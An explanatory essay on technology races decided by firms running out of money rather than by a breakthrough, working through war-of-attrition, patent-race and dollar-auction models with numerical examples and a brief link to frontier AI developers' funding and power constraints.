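# Technology races decided by running out of resources rather than by a breakthrough

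## How a technology race can end without a breakthrough

A technology race is a contest in which two or more firms, laboratories or states spend heavily to reach the same technical goal, and most of the reward goes to one of them. This reward, called the prize and written V in formulas, might be a patent, a market or a military advantage. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) use "race" for markets where the first inventor earns a substantial premium. A market can qualify even if imitators can get around the patent, as long as inventing slightly later earns a firm much less than inventing slightly earlier.

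The familiar end to a technology race is a breakthrough, the discovery or product that wins the race for whoever reaches it first. A race can also end in exhaustion, when one competitor can no longer fund or supply its effort and has to leave. Economists developed the theories of these two endings in different areas of the field. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models rivals whose progress raises the risk of a shared disaster, still reviews R&D races and wars of attrition under separate headings.

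Whether a race ends through exhaustion or a breakthrough matters to developers of advanced AI, some of which may be unable to keep securing the capital and electricity they need. A developer close to running out might cut testing or safeguards to save money, or it might expand them. Predicting which it will do, and when, first requires a definition of running out, because several other situations look like exhaustion from outside.

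### Being forced out and choosing to leave

A competitor's exit from a technology race is forced if it has run out of resources but would rather continue. The exit is voluntary if the competitor still has resources but no longer thinks the race is worth spending them on. Two firms could announce the closure of a laboratory in identical press releases even though one has no money left and has been refused by every lender, while the other has three years of cash and has decided to build something else with it.

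Much of the economic theory of exit concerns firms that choose to leave a market. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms, each of which knows its own costs but not its rival's. The longer the rival stays, the more each firm suspects that the rival's costs are low. Each firm chooses only when to leave.

A firm that was losing money when it quit was not necessarily forced out, either. *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2011) fits a version of that model to American cinemas between 1949 and 1955, when television was taking their audience. In the estimated model, cinemas stayed open at a loss if they expected to outlast their competitors and gain the local market.

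Sometimes every competitor in a race gives up. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) gives the example of "fifth generation" computers, massively parallel machines that teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the European programme pursued from the mid-1980s. All of them gave up without a breakthrough in the early 1990s, after the few machines they had built failed commercially. On this account, the idea failed before the teams ran out of money.

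The two kinds of exit are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. In his lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) points out that a player who is bound to run out of resources at a known date is also bound to lose, and would do better to quit at the start. A budget limit that everyone can foresee may therefore cause a firm to quit early and voluntarily, with cash still in the bank, so nobody would ever see it run out. A firm that fights on until its money is gone presumably had some reason for hope, such as a new investor or a rival in worse shape.

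### Money, chance and plans

Burn rate is the cash a firm spends per year beyond what it earns. A firm that spends $5 billion a year and earns $2 billion has a burn rate of $3 billion. Runway is the time until cash runs out, calculated by dividing available cash by burn rate. With $6 billion on hand, this firm has a runway of two years. If it cuts its burn rate to $2 billion, it has three years.

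A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. If the hazard rate of a breakthrough is a constant 0.2 per year, the average wait is five years. The actual wait varies widely, with about an 18% chance of success in the first year and a 37% chance of no breakthrough after five. A hazard rate can also describe a rival's departure from the race.

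An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each competitor, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. For example, suppose two firms are competing, and for each of them outlasting the other is worth 10 and staying one more month costs 1. If the rival has a 10% chance of leaving in any month, staying another month brings an expected gain of 10% of 10, or 1. This equals the cost, so staying and leaving are equally good. If both firms leave at random at that rate, neither can do better by switching plans, so the pair of plans is an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

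Executives do not decide at random how long to stay in a race, and the theory does not require them to. Maynard Smith (1974), who introduced the war of attrition in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, noted that a population of animals, each with its own fixed persistence, can produce the same spread of outcomes as animals that each behave at random. An opponent that cannot tell how long a particular animal will persist faces the same odds in either population.

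### What outlasting a rival is worth

In a war of attrition, each side uses up resources for as long as it stays in, and the prize goes to whoever stays longest. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, define it by two properties: a player's return from conceding falls the later it concedes, but at every moment each player would rather have the other concede first. The prize already exists, and a player gets it when the rival concedes, without having to discover anything.

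Maynard Smith was describing displays, contests without physical contact that the more persistent animal wins. He distinguished them from tournaments, such as two stags pushing with locked antlers, which the larger and healthier animal wins. His analysis is mainly about persistence, which an animal can vary from one contest to the next, unlike its size. A technology race that ends in exhaustion fits neither category neatly. The competitors try to outlast each other, as in a display, but the loser quits because it has run out of resources.

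In a patent race, firms spend money for a chance of discovery, and the first to succeed takes the prize. In the classic models, which *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) summarises, each firm's investment determines its hazard rate, the rate at which it is likely to make the discovery if it hasn't already. Its chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, so a firm with a rate of 0.2 will beat a rival with a rate of 0.1 two times in three. It is also possible that no firm makes the discovery, and *Distributional Competition* (2026) allows for this by defining the race so that a firm's breakthrough time can be infinite.

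Now let one of two firms leave. In the war of attrition, the survivor has won. In the patent race the survivor has one competitor fewer and still has to make the discovery. Everything else in the subject depends on this distinction, and it is possible to put a size on it. For two equal firms in the last stage of a patent race, Fudenberg and colleagues derive the value of being in the race as

(θV − c) / (r + 2θ) with the rival present, and (θV − c) / (r + θ) alone.

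Suppose two firms race for a prize of 100. Each has a hazard rate of discovery (θ) of 0.2 a year and spends 5 a year on research (c). The discount rate (r), the yearly rate at which later money counts for less, is 0.05. While both firms compete, the race is worth (0.2 × 100 − 5)/(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05), or about 33, to each. If one exits, the race is worth (0.2 × 100 − 5)/(0.2 + 0.05), or 60, to the other, a gain of about 27. In a war of attrition over the same prize, the remaining firm would receive the full 100 as soon as its rival left.

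When r is above zero, the gain is always less than a doubling because the discovery takes longer. With the rival gone, the survivor's chance of making the discovery rises from one half to certainty, provided it can keep going. But one laboratory needs five years on average to find the answer, compared with two and a half years for two laboratories, and the survivor pays for research all that time. A firm in a war of attrition therefore has a strong motive to wait for its rival's collapse or to hasten it. The motive is weaker in a patent race, and weaker still for a firm that will soon run out of money itself.

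A firm's exit also gives its rivals information. Moscarini and Squintani study an R&D race in which each firm has private information about whether the invention is feasible. In a war of attrition, a rival's staying is bad news because the rival is more likely to win, but in their race it is good news because the rival must have seen something promising. When the rival quits, the survivor learns that the rival's information was worse than expected. The survivor may then quit immediately and regret not leaving sooner, which they call the "survivor's curse". Firms in their model always leave by choice, but a rival that leaves only because it has run out of money gives the survivor much less information about the technology, if the survivor can tell that this was the reason.

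### When moving early wins

In a pre-emption contest, the advantage goes to whoever moves first. The standard case is the adoption of a technology that already exists. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes a model in which adopting becomes cheaper every year, but a sole adopter earns more than either firm earns once both have adopted. Each firm would like to wait for the lower price, but risks losing the sole adopter's profits if the other goes first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms this threat equalises their gains, because each is willing to adopt a little earlier than the other until leading is worth no more than following.

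Players in a war of attrition therefore use up time waiting for their rivals to quit, while players in a pre-emption contest hurry and give up time they could have used.

Pre-emption can also end a patent race before anyone has discovered anything or run short of money. Fudenberg and colleagues consider two firms whose chance of making the discovery at any given moment rises with experience, in a field where research would be profitable for one firm but not for two. One firm starts slightly earlier. If both carry on, the early firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor, after which it will not leave. The follower expects this, so it drops out at the beginning, however small the head start. The result depends on the follower having no way to overtake. If research proceeds in stages, a lucky follower can finish the first stage ahead of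 the leader, so staying in the race may be worthwhile.

A lead does not always decide a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition among three AI laboratories. In the model, a laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with one third when all three are level. The two trailing laboratories still have enough chance of winning to justify spending more on the race.

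A contest can also change from one kind to another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep developing regardless of what their rivals do while the risk of disaster is low relative to profit. When the risk is high, each firm would stop if the other did. But if each can see that the other has stopped only after a delay, each wants to stop second, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the race has become a war of attrition. A firm that stops in this model keeps earning from what it has built, so stopping is not exit in the sense used above.

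### Stocks and flows

A firm that spends more than it earns draws down its cash and unused credit each year, and it has to leave the race when both run out. Competitors may need to build up their reserves before the contest begins. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) gives the example of a company that must build up inventory or arrange a costly line of credit before it can fight a price war.

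Electricity is a flow, so a limited supply delays a developer but does not force it out of the race. A 100-megawatt connection can deliver at most 876 gigawatt-hours in a year, and using all of it this year does not reduce the amount available next year. A project that needs twice that amount will take at least two years.

In the patent race above, suppose a power cap halves one firm's hazard rate to 0.1 while its rival stays at 0.2 and research still costs 5 a year. The capped firm's chance of being first drops from one half to one third, and the value of its position falls from 33 to about 14. Because that value is still positive, the firm has no reason to leave. It would choose to leave only if the cap pushed its hazard rate below 0.05, where the expected yearly gain would be less than the cost. A cap can also force the firm out indirectly, because slower progress means more years of spending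 before any prize arrives, and the firm may run out of money first.

### A test for exhaustion

A race counts as "decided by exhaustion" if it meets three conditions.

1. The loser still had a technical path, meaning a line of work that could plausibly have reached the goal with more time and money.
2. The loser's exit was forced.
3. The winner did not need a decisive discovery to prevail. What it already had was enough once the rival was gone.

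These conditions are deliberately strict. They exclude fifth-generation computing because the technical approach itself disappointed and nobody won. They also exclude a follower that drops out because its rival has a small head start, since the follower chose to leave. The last condition probably excludes the most cases. If one firm goes bankrupt and its rival makes the discovery three years later, running out of resources removed a competitor, but the breakthrough still decided the race.

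The hardest condition to judge is whether the losing firm still had a technical path to success. Real projects run into dead ends, but theoretical models often leave them out. In what Doraszelski (2003) calls memoryless models, past research has no effect on the current chance of discovery, so any firm that can pay still has a path. Investors often refuse to fund a project because they think it has reached a dead end, and the firm then runs out of money partly because of their doubts about its technology. If another team later succeeded by the same route, that is evidence that the path was open. Without such evidence, a bankruptcy shows that the firm was forced out, but not whether it could have won.

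## The war of attrition between players who cannot run out

The simplest war of attrition has no budget limits. In Maynard Smith's 1974 version, each of two contestants chooses only how much to spend before giving up. When the less persistent one gives up, both have spent the same amount, and the winner has spent less than it was willing to. Applied to firms, the model assumes that they have unlimited funds and care only about whether the money is well spent.

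Suppose two firms compete for a $20 billion prize, and each plans to quit after spending $8 billion. Each has an even chance of winning and gains $2 billion on average. But a firm that held out slightly longer would win for certain and gain almost $12 billion. If both firms instead planned to spend $12 billion, each would lose $2 billion on average and would do better to quit at the start. Maynard Smith showed that no fixed spending limit is stable, so a firm's exit time has to be unpredictable to its rival.

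### How fast each firm leaves

The equilibrium generalises the earlier example, in which a 10% monthly chance of the rival's exit just covered the cost of staying. Let c_i be what firm i spends per year while it stays in, V_i what winning is worth to it, and h_j the hazard rate at which its rival, firm j, leaves. Staying for a short time dt costs firm i c_i × dt and brings a chance h_j × dt of winning V_i. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

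h_j = c_i / V_i.

If firm j quit at a rate higher than h_j, firm i would stay for certain, and if the rate were lower, firm i would quit now. The same holds with the firms' roles reversed. Both rates are constant over time, so the chance that firm j is still in the race after t years is e^(−h_j t).

Now suppose each firm spends $2 billion a year competing for the $20 billion prize. Each leaves at a rate of 2/20, or 0.10 a year. The contest ends when either firm leaves, at a combined rate of 0.20 a year, so it lasts five years on average. Together the firms spend $4 billion a year, so their expected joint spending is $20 billion, the whole value of the prize. Economists call this loss rent dissipation. It is complete here because each firm spends an average of $10 billion for a 50% chance at $20 billion, so its expected gain is zero.

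Maynard Smith noticed that this looks absurd for animals, which could not survive if they used up all the energy in their food fighting over it. He answered that V measures the winner's advantage over the loser, who can usually find other food. For a firm, V is likewise the value of winning the market minus the value of whatever the firm would do after losing.

In the 37% of contests that last longer than five years, the firms jointly spend more than the prize is worth. About 14% last longer than ten years, and then even the winner has spent more than it gains. Neither firm has made a mistake by staying so long, because the money already spent is gone either way, and another year still costs about $2 billion for roughly a 10% chance of $20 billion. For the same reason, c_i includes only spending that the firm would save by leaving. If $0.5 billion of the $2 billion is rent the firm must pay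 even if it leaves, c_i is $1.5 billion, and the firm is willing to wait even if its rival leaves at a rate of only 0.075.

A firm might try to end the contest early by announcing that it will never quit. Maynard Smith argued that such announcements have no effect, because if they worked, every contestant would make one. A contestant also gains nothing by revealing its true limit, so it should appear no less determined as that limit approaches, until it gives up. He cited observations of Siamese fighting fish as fairly good support. Their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual loser behaved much like the eventual winner until close to the end.

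### The firm with less to gain usually wins

Oddly, the formula implies that when the prizes differ, the firm with less to gain usually wins. Suppose winning is worth $20 billion to firm A but only $10 billion to firm B, and both still spend $2 billion a year. To keep A willing to wait, B must leave at a rate of 2/20, or 0.10. To keep B willing, A must leave at a rate of 2/10, or 0.20. A therefore leaves first two times in three.

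Costs have a similarly strange effect. If both prizes are $20 billion but A spends $4 billion a year to B's $2 billion, B has to leave at a rate of 0.20 a year and A at 0.10, so the firm that spends faster wins two times in three. This happens because each firm's exit rate depends on its rival's costs and prize, not its own. A firm with a lot to gain will stay even when its rival is unlikely to leave, so its rival leaves only rarely.

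Few economists take this as a prediction. Levin, whose notes use the same two-to-one example, suggests it may be more realistic for the player with less to gain to drop out immediately. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) calls the mixed equilibrium "quirky" and reports that earlier theorists also found it troubling.

### Equilibria in which one side leaves at once

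The same game also has an equilibrium in which one firm exits immediately. If B is certain to stay for ever, A can only lose money by waiting and should leave at the start. If A leaves at the start, B's plan to stay for ever costs it nothing. Neither firm can gain by changing its plan, and neither wastes money. The same argument holds with the names swapped, so it doesn't show which firm will win.

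There are many equilibria between these extremes. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson show that one player may leave at time zero with positive probability and, if that player stays, both then leave at the rates derived above. Only one player can do this, because if both might leave at the start, each would gain by waiting an instant to see whether the other had left.

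In the $20 billion example, suppose B has a one-half chance of leaving at the start. The expected length of the contest falls from five years to two and a half, and expected joint spending falls to $10 billion. B still gains nothing on average, but A now gains $10 billion. Depending on the chance that B leaves at the start, the same costs and prize are consistent with any average length from zero to five years. At this stage, the theory doesn't predict who wins or how much the firms waste.

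A convention can settle the contest. Maynard Smith considered cases in which both sides can see a difference between them that does not affect their strength, such as which arrived first. The rule "the first to arrive stays and the other retreats at once" is then stable, and so is its opposite. He described an experiment in which Hans Kummer left a male and a female baboon together for 15 minutes and then let in a second male that had been watching. The newcomer avoided a fight. When Kummer later swapped the males' roles and used a different female, the newcomer again gave way, so the first result was not due to one male being stronger. The model cannot show whether firms follow such conventions.

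*Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985) resolves the ambiguity for shrinking industries without relying on a convention. When firms have the same unit costs but different sizes, the largest firm leaves first in the only equilibrium where every threat is credible. A small firm can stay profitable in a market that has become too small for a large one, so the large firm cannot expect to outlast it. Large economies of scale can reverse the order.

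### What private information changes

Firms in the games above know each other's costs and prizes. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model of exit they do not, and there is a single equilibrium. A simplified version by Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, makes the mechanism easier to follow. A firm with running cost c earns revenue R_D while it shares the market and R_M once it is alone, with future profits discounted at a rate r. It leaves when the rival's hazard rate of exit, h, falls to the point where

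c − R_D = h × (R_M − c) / r.

The left side is the loss from staying a moment longer, and the right side is the chance that the rival leaves multiplied by the value of having the market alone. The paper's laboratory experiment used R_D = 100, R_M = 400 and r = 0.01 per second. With these values, a firm with a cost of 250 loses 150 a second and would gain 15,000 if its rival left, so it stays only if the rival's chance of leaving is at least 1% a second. A firm with a cost of 350 loses 250 a second and would gain 5,000, so it needs a chance of at least 5%. Each firm now has a definite exit time, which is earlier the higher its cost.

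Private information alone does not guarantee a single equilibrium in a war of attrition. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found a continuum of equilibria in a game with private information. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) gives examples in which one player can be arbitrarily more aggressive than the other. In one of these equilibria, a player stays four times as long as an opponent who values the prize equally.

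Fudenberg and Tirole remove the ambiguity in their model by also assuming that each firm has some chance of having costs so low that it would make money even in a shared market. Such a firm never leaves. A loss-making firm can then no longer plan to stay for ever without risking endless losses, because its rival might never leave, so it has to choose a time to stop.

Even a small chance of facing such a rival has a large effect. If the firms with prizes of $20 billion and $10 billion each have a 1% chance of being a type that never quits, then by Levin's formula the firm with less to gain leaves at the very start with a probability of 90%. If the chance is 0.01%, that probability rises to 99%. This removes the strange prediction of the mixed equilibrium, along with most of the fighting.

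Myatt extends this result to players whose valuations are private. As the chance that a player can never quit shrinks towards zero, the player that looks weaker beforehand almost always quits at once, even if it values the prize more. This gives firms a reason to spend money on looking strong. It also makes long contests hard to explain, unless the firms look nearly equal or each has a substantial chance of never quitting.

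Oprea and colleagues tested the model on nearly 200 people, who each played 20 rounds in randomly matched pairs. In the last ten rounds, counting only those long enough for the predicted exit to occur, the higher-cost player left first 76% of the time and the lower-cost player 18%, and the remaining rounds ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost player left first almost every time, and the median exit time matched the prediction. This is good evidence that people can behave as the model predicts without solving its equations, though the stakes averaged about $15 and the players knew the range of possible costs. Oprea and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bilodeau and others (2004) that fit the theory less well. Three players had full information, and the one who should have conceded according to theory did so only 41% of the time.

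### More than two firms

With more than two firms, the outcome depends on whether a firm that quits can stop paying. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) study N + K firms competing for N prizes. If quitting ends a firm's costs, the K − 1 firms that value winning least drop out immediately. With five firms and one prize, for example, three leave at the start and two keep competing.

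To see why, suppose three firms remain and one is about to leave. It knows that both of the others will outlast it, so its last few weeks of spending cannot win it anything. It would have done better to leave a little earlier, and the same reasoning applies at that earlier point. Waiting is worthwhile only when one more departure would decide the contest.

The sorting works even though the firms' valuations are secret. In Levin's account of the proof, a firm that quits keeps paying some fraction of its costs until the contest ends. If the fraction is one tenth, the stage with three firms runs ten times as fast as it would if quitters paid in full, and the stage with four firms runs a hundred times as fast. As the fraction approaches zero, so does the length of every stage before the last, but the firms still quit in order, starting with the one that values the prize least.

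The other case is a contest over technical standards, in which every firm loses money until the industry settles on one design, even firms that have given up on their own design. If firms that quit keep paying their full costs, when a firm quits doesn't depend on how many rivals it has or what they do. Quitting then saves a firm money only if it makes the contest end sooner.

Continued payments also make the contest more wasteful. Levin works through an example with three firms, one prize and valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. If firms that quit keep paying half their costs until the contest ends, expected total spending is 0.75, which is also the average value of the prize to the winner. If they pay nothing after quitting, expected total spending is 0.5. A technology race between several firms might therefore shrink quickly to two if the others can stop paying when they quit, but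 last longer and cost more if they can't.

### Every exit is a choice

The firms in these models never run out of money, so none of the contests would count as decided by exhaustion. In the $20 billion example, one contest in a hundred lasts more than 23 years, by which time each firm has spent over $46 billion, more than twice what the prize is worth. Few firms could find a lender for such a plan, so the assumption of unlimited funds matters a great deal.

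In half of the sessions of Oprea and colleagues' experiment, staying in the market cost players money from a starting fund, so they could go bankrupt. In the other half, it cost them only earnings they could have had elsewhere. Players behaved much the same in both, as the theory predicts. The experimenters had made the fund large enough to cover the expected losses, and it ran out only three times. Each time, they removed the player from the market. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about forced exit.

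The basic model also fixes each firm's rate of spending. In *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (2006), Agastya and McAfee object that real competitors can spend more when it matters, and that a small firm may be fighting to survive against a large one that would survive defeat. Their example is Netscape, the young browser company that competed with Microsoft in the 1990s.

Adding a budget would matter little if it surprised both firms. In the mixed equilibrium, staying is worth no more to a firm than leaving, so a firm whose money unexpectedly ran out in the sixth year would lose nothing on average by leaving. But if the rival can see the budget, it may decide to wait for the money to run out, which can change the order of exit. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model the firm with higher costs leaves first, but that firm may survive if it has ten years of cash and its more efficient rival has two.

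## What finite budgets do to a war of attrition

Suppose the two firms competing for the $20 billion prize still spend $2 billion a year each, but firm A has $12 billion, firm B has $8 billion, and nobody will lend either of them more. A can last six years and B four, and each firm knows both figures. So B should leave on the first day, though the two might have fought for years if their funds were unlimited.

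To see why, suppose the firms take turns. Each year A pays $2 billion or quits, then B does the same, and when one quits the other takes the prize. By the fifth year A would have $4 billion left and B nothing. A would certainly pay another $2 billion, because B could not match it and A would collect $20 billion. In the fourth year B would have $2 billion left, but paying it would only carry the contest into a fifth year that B is sure to lose, so B should quit and keep the money. A knows that its own fourth-year payment will make B quit, so it will certainly make that payment, and B's third-year payment would therefore also be wasted. The same reasoning, called backward induction, eliminates B's second payment and then its first. B therefore quits in the first year with all $8 billion, and A wins after paying $2 billion.

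*Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) proves that when players take turns and can add only a small fixed amount each time, the one with the larger budget wins, whatever the prize is worth to each. If A had the larger budget, B would leave at once even if A valued winning at only $5 billion and B at $20 billion. A gap of a single payment is enough, even when the budgets are far larger than the prize. By the same reasoning, a firm with $1,000 billion should quit at once against one with $1,002 billion, although it could keep going for 500 years. Real firms seem very unlikely to quit for that reason.

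If the firms spend at different rates, the one whose money lasts longer wins, even if its budget is smaller. If A spent $4 billion a year, its $12 billion would last only three years, and A would leave first.

B would have stayed and won with $14 billion, so money decides this race. But B leaves voluntarily, so the race does not meet the test for exhaustion set out earlier. Counting bankruptcies will therefore miss some of the races that budgets decided. Finding them would require evidence that the loser would have stayed with more money, which is much harder to get than a bankruptcy filing.

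### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) introduced the dollar auction, in which two people bid for a dollar bill. The higher bidder gets it, but both pay what they bid. Suppose one has bid 5 cents and the other 10. The first can quit and lose 5 cents, or bid 15 in the hope of gaining 85. Bidders still have a reason to raise when the bidding reaches a dollar. A bidder at 95 cents whose rival has bid $1.00 loses 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 cents if a bid of $1.05 wins.

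O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, solved the game by giving the bidders limited money. If each has $2.50 and bids in nickels, the stake s is 20 units and each budget b is 50. Bidders may raise by as much as they like, and O'Neill assumes that a bidder who would do equally well either way stays silent. So nobody will raise their own bid by more than 19 units, because paying another dollar to win a dollar gains nothing.

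Again, start at the end. A bid of 50 wins because the rival cannot go higher. A bidder who already stands at 31 can add 19 and reach 50, so a rival who is still below 31 has no good reply and should quit. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 12 can add 19 and reach 31. The first bidder should therefore open with 12 units, or $0.60, and the other should say nothing. The opener gains 40 cents. In general, the right opening bid is

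(b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. With these numbers, 49 divided by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12.

O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction traps people only because they are in some way irrational. But his solution is very sensitive to the size of the budgets. If each bidder has $2.85, the opener bids 95 cents and gains 5 cents, whereas if each has $2.90, the opener bids 5 cents and gains 95 cents. A bidder who opened with 5 cents, wrongly believing that both had $2.90 when they had $2.85, would lose to a reply of 95 cents. Bidders therefore need to know each other's budgets to within 2%, and few companies know their own future funding that well.

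Unequal budgets make the solution simpler but give an advantage to whoever moves first. As Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015) explain in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, a richer first bidder should open with 5 cents, and the poorer one should then give up. But if the poorer bidder goes first, it can win by opening with 95 cents, because the richer one would have to pay a full dollar to win a dollar. In the contest between A and B, the poorer firm could not make a similarly large opening bid because neither firm could spend faster than $2 billion a year.

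### Committing a large sum at once

A firm makes a jump bid when it commits a large sum at once, for example by paying for a whole factory instead of another month of research. Dekel and colleagues show that if budgets are unlimited and jump bids are possible, the firm with more to gain wins immediately. This reverses the odd result of the mixed equilibrium, in which the firm with less to gain usually won. The firm that values the prize more could always commit an amount its rival would not want to match, and the rival knows this, so it leaves before the jump bid is made.

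With both jumps and budgets, each firm's strength is usually the smaller of its budget and the value of the prize to it. In the original example, A's strength is 12 and B's is 8, so A wins regardless of who moves first. Jumps don't help B, because A can outspend B's entire budget and still make a profit.

Now suppose again that the prize is worth only $5 billion to A, but $20 billion to B. A's strength falls to 5. If B moves first, it can commit $6 billion, and A will not pay more than $5 billion to overtake it. If A moves first, it can commit $4 billion. B can reply with at most its full $8 billion, and A would then add slightly more than $4 billion to win a prize worth $5 billion, since its first $4 billion is gone either way. B foresees this and drops out. A's budget decides the outcome even though it is more than twice what A stands to win.

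Leininger (1988), in *Patent Competition, Rent Dissipation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, had already obtained similar results for a contest between an established monopolist and a new entrant. In Leininger's model, the entrant can win and make a profit even though the monopolist values the patent more, since losing it would mean facing a competitor. The two research budgets and the order of play determine who wins, and the budgets also determine how much of the patent's value the winner has to spend to get it. Leininger took this to mean that how a patent system works depends heavily on which firms can borrow for research.

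### Equal budgets and self-imposed limits

Dekel and colleagues report that when players cannot jump, the results are essentially the same whether they alternate or move simultaneously. They are less sure about contests with jumps. In the version with unlimited budgets, it is still an equilibrium under simultaneous moves for the player with less to gain to exit immediately, but they could not rule out other equilibria.

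Dekel and colleagues let the second player win ties, so one side has an edge even when budgets are equal. Suppose instead that A and B have $8 billion each, run out on the same day, and have an even chance of taking the prize. If both fight to the end, each gains $2 billion on average. This plan was unstable with unlimited funds, but here neither firm can outlast the other, so both may spend everything even though each knows exactly how much the other has. If each had more than $10 billion, fighting to the end would cost more than an even chance at the prize is worth, and the firms would sometimes quit early. If one firm had clearly more money, the other would again leave at once.

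Hwang and Koh (2024), in *Wars of attrition with spending constraints*, let the players differ in both their costs and how much they value the prize. Each player plans when to give up, and its budget limits how late that can be. They find a mixed-strategy equilibrium whose form depends on whether each player's budget constrains its choice. In Dekel and colleagues' alternating game, by contrast, a single finite budget rules out mixed strategies.

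A firm may also set its own limit before the race begins. In Foster's *Wars of Attrition with Endogenously Determined Budget Constraints* (2018), players first choose how much to invest, and that amount limits how long they can compete. In the symmetric equilibrium, they choose the amount at random and plan to use all of it.

Foster's model also allows for money that a player cannot fully recover, which makes using up the budget more attractive. Suppose a firm has put $8 billion into specialised equipment and could resell whatever it doesn't use for a quarter of its cost. Using up another $2 billion of equipment then costs the firm only the $0.5 billion resale value. This firm might sensibly continue long after a firm holding cash would have stopped.

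The losers in Foster's model run out of a budget that they set themselves. Their exit is forced only if they could not have added to that budget, so a company with plenty of cash that closes a project for using up its budget has left voluntarily.

### Hiding how much money is left

All these results change if a firm can conceal its budget. Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu (2023), in *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, study two players who each have a large or small budget that the other cannot see. In their main equilibrium, players with large budgets keep fighting, and those with small budgets also fight until their money runs out, to look rich.

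Suppose A and B each have an even chance of having $12 billion or $8 billion, and B wins if both turn out to be rich. Huangfu and colleagues' formulas then imply that A quits at the start about 25% of the time, and only if it is poor. If A stays, each firm leaves at a rate of 10% a year, just as with unlimited funds, but only poor firms leave during this period. A poor firm can bluff because its rival cannot tell it from a rich one until the four years are up.

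About a third of these contests last the full four years. By then a poor firm has no money left, so any firm that pays again must be rich. In about one contest in twelve, B turns out to have been bluffing and has spent its last dollar, so an outsider could see that its exit was forced. Such exits are rare because most bluffers give up while they still have money.

Bluffing works only if the rival has real doubts. With the same budgets and prize, even a rich A would quit at once if it thought B was more than 67% likely to be rich. The chance that B was bluffing would be too small to justify the cost of finding out.

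Huangfu and colleagues also consider budgets that can take any value within a range. Under a condition on how budgets are distributed, they find that players with budgets below a cutoff give up before their money is gone, while those above it stay until they have spent everything. Late in the contest, a remaining rival is increasingly likely to be near its own limit, so spending the last dollar is worthwhile. The losers that go bankrupt in such a race would therefore be the better-funded ones, since the poorest firms would have left earlier with cash in hand.

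Hidden budgets also affect firms that have plenty of money. *On the Continuous Equilibria of Affiliated-Value, All-Pay Auctions with Private Budget Constraints* (Kotowski and Li, 2013) models a war of attrition in which players differ in their budgets and in what they believe the prize is worth. In the model, players with enough money are willing to spend more than they would if nobody had a budget limit, because holding out longer beats rivals that would like to continue but can't afford to, as well as rivals that value the prize less.

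Firms have a reason to exaggerate their resources. Huangfu and colleagues point to labour unions, which build up strike funds before wage negotiations and make sure employers know about them. But a player may also want to look poor. Waniek and colleagues consider an auction for a dollar with a "malicious" bidder, who cares only about making the other bidder lose money. If the malicious bidder has $2.50 and the other has more, the malicious bidder can drive the price up until the other pays $2.55 for the dollar, a loss of $1.55. A malicious bidder with the larger budget can inflict a loss of only 95 cents, because an opponent who knows it has less money gives up sooner. They therefore advise a malicious bidder to hide the size of its budget.

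### Why a firm would fight until its money is gone

If both firms know that one can clearly last longer, the other should leave at the start. When a firm does fight until its money is gone, one of the assumptions was probably wrong. The firm may not have known its rival's budget. It may have expected a rescue, since a backer willing to add $6 billion to B's $8 billion would make B the richer firm. Or it may have misjudged its chances.

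Hidden budgets are more plausible for some firms than for others. Huangfu and colleagues mention Circuit City, an American electronics retailer that went bankrupt after more than ten years of price competition with Best Buy. Both were public companies that published their accounts, so neither could hide how much cash it had, though each may have been able to hide how much it could still borrow or earn.

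Some models produce long fights without any of these explanations. In Gieczewski's *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (2023), the cost of fighting changes at random and both players can see it. Each keeps fighting until conditions become bad enough for it to surrender. Agastya and McAfee treat a war as a series of battles, so a weaker player may continue because winning the next one would improve its position. Neither explanation depends on running out of money, but a firm that was right to continue under such conditions could still run out after a stretch of bad luck.

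However, random changes in payoffs do not always lead to a fight. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, by Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, shows that the mixed equilibria disappear if payoffs during the war vary randomly and the players would receive different amounts on leaving. An explanation of a real fight that relies on firms choosing their exit times at random is therefore fragile, even without budget limits.

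Experiments with the dollar auction partly test this inference. Waniek and colleagues report that the dollar usually sells for considerably more than a dollar, whereas O'Neill's solution has a single bid below a dollar. Hidden budgets are a poor explanation for the difference, since most people can easily afford to lose a few dollars. Bidders don't expect a rescue either. The remaining explanation is misjudgment, unless the bidders are following some other equilibrium or want something besides money.

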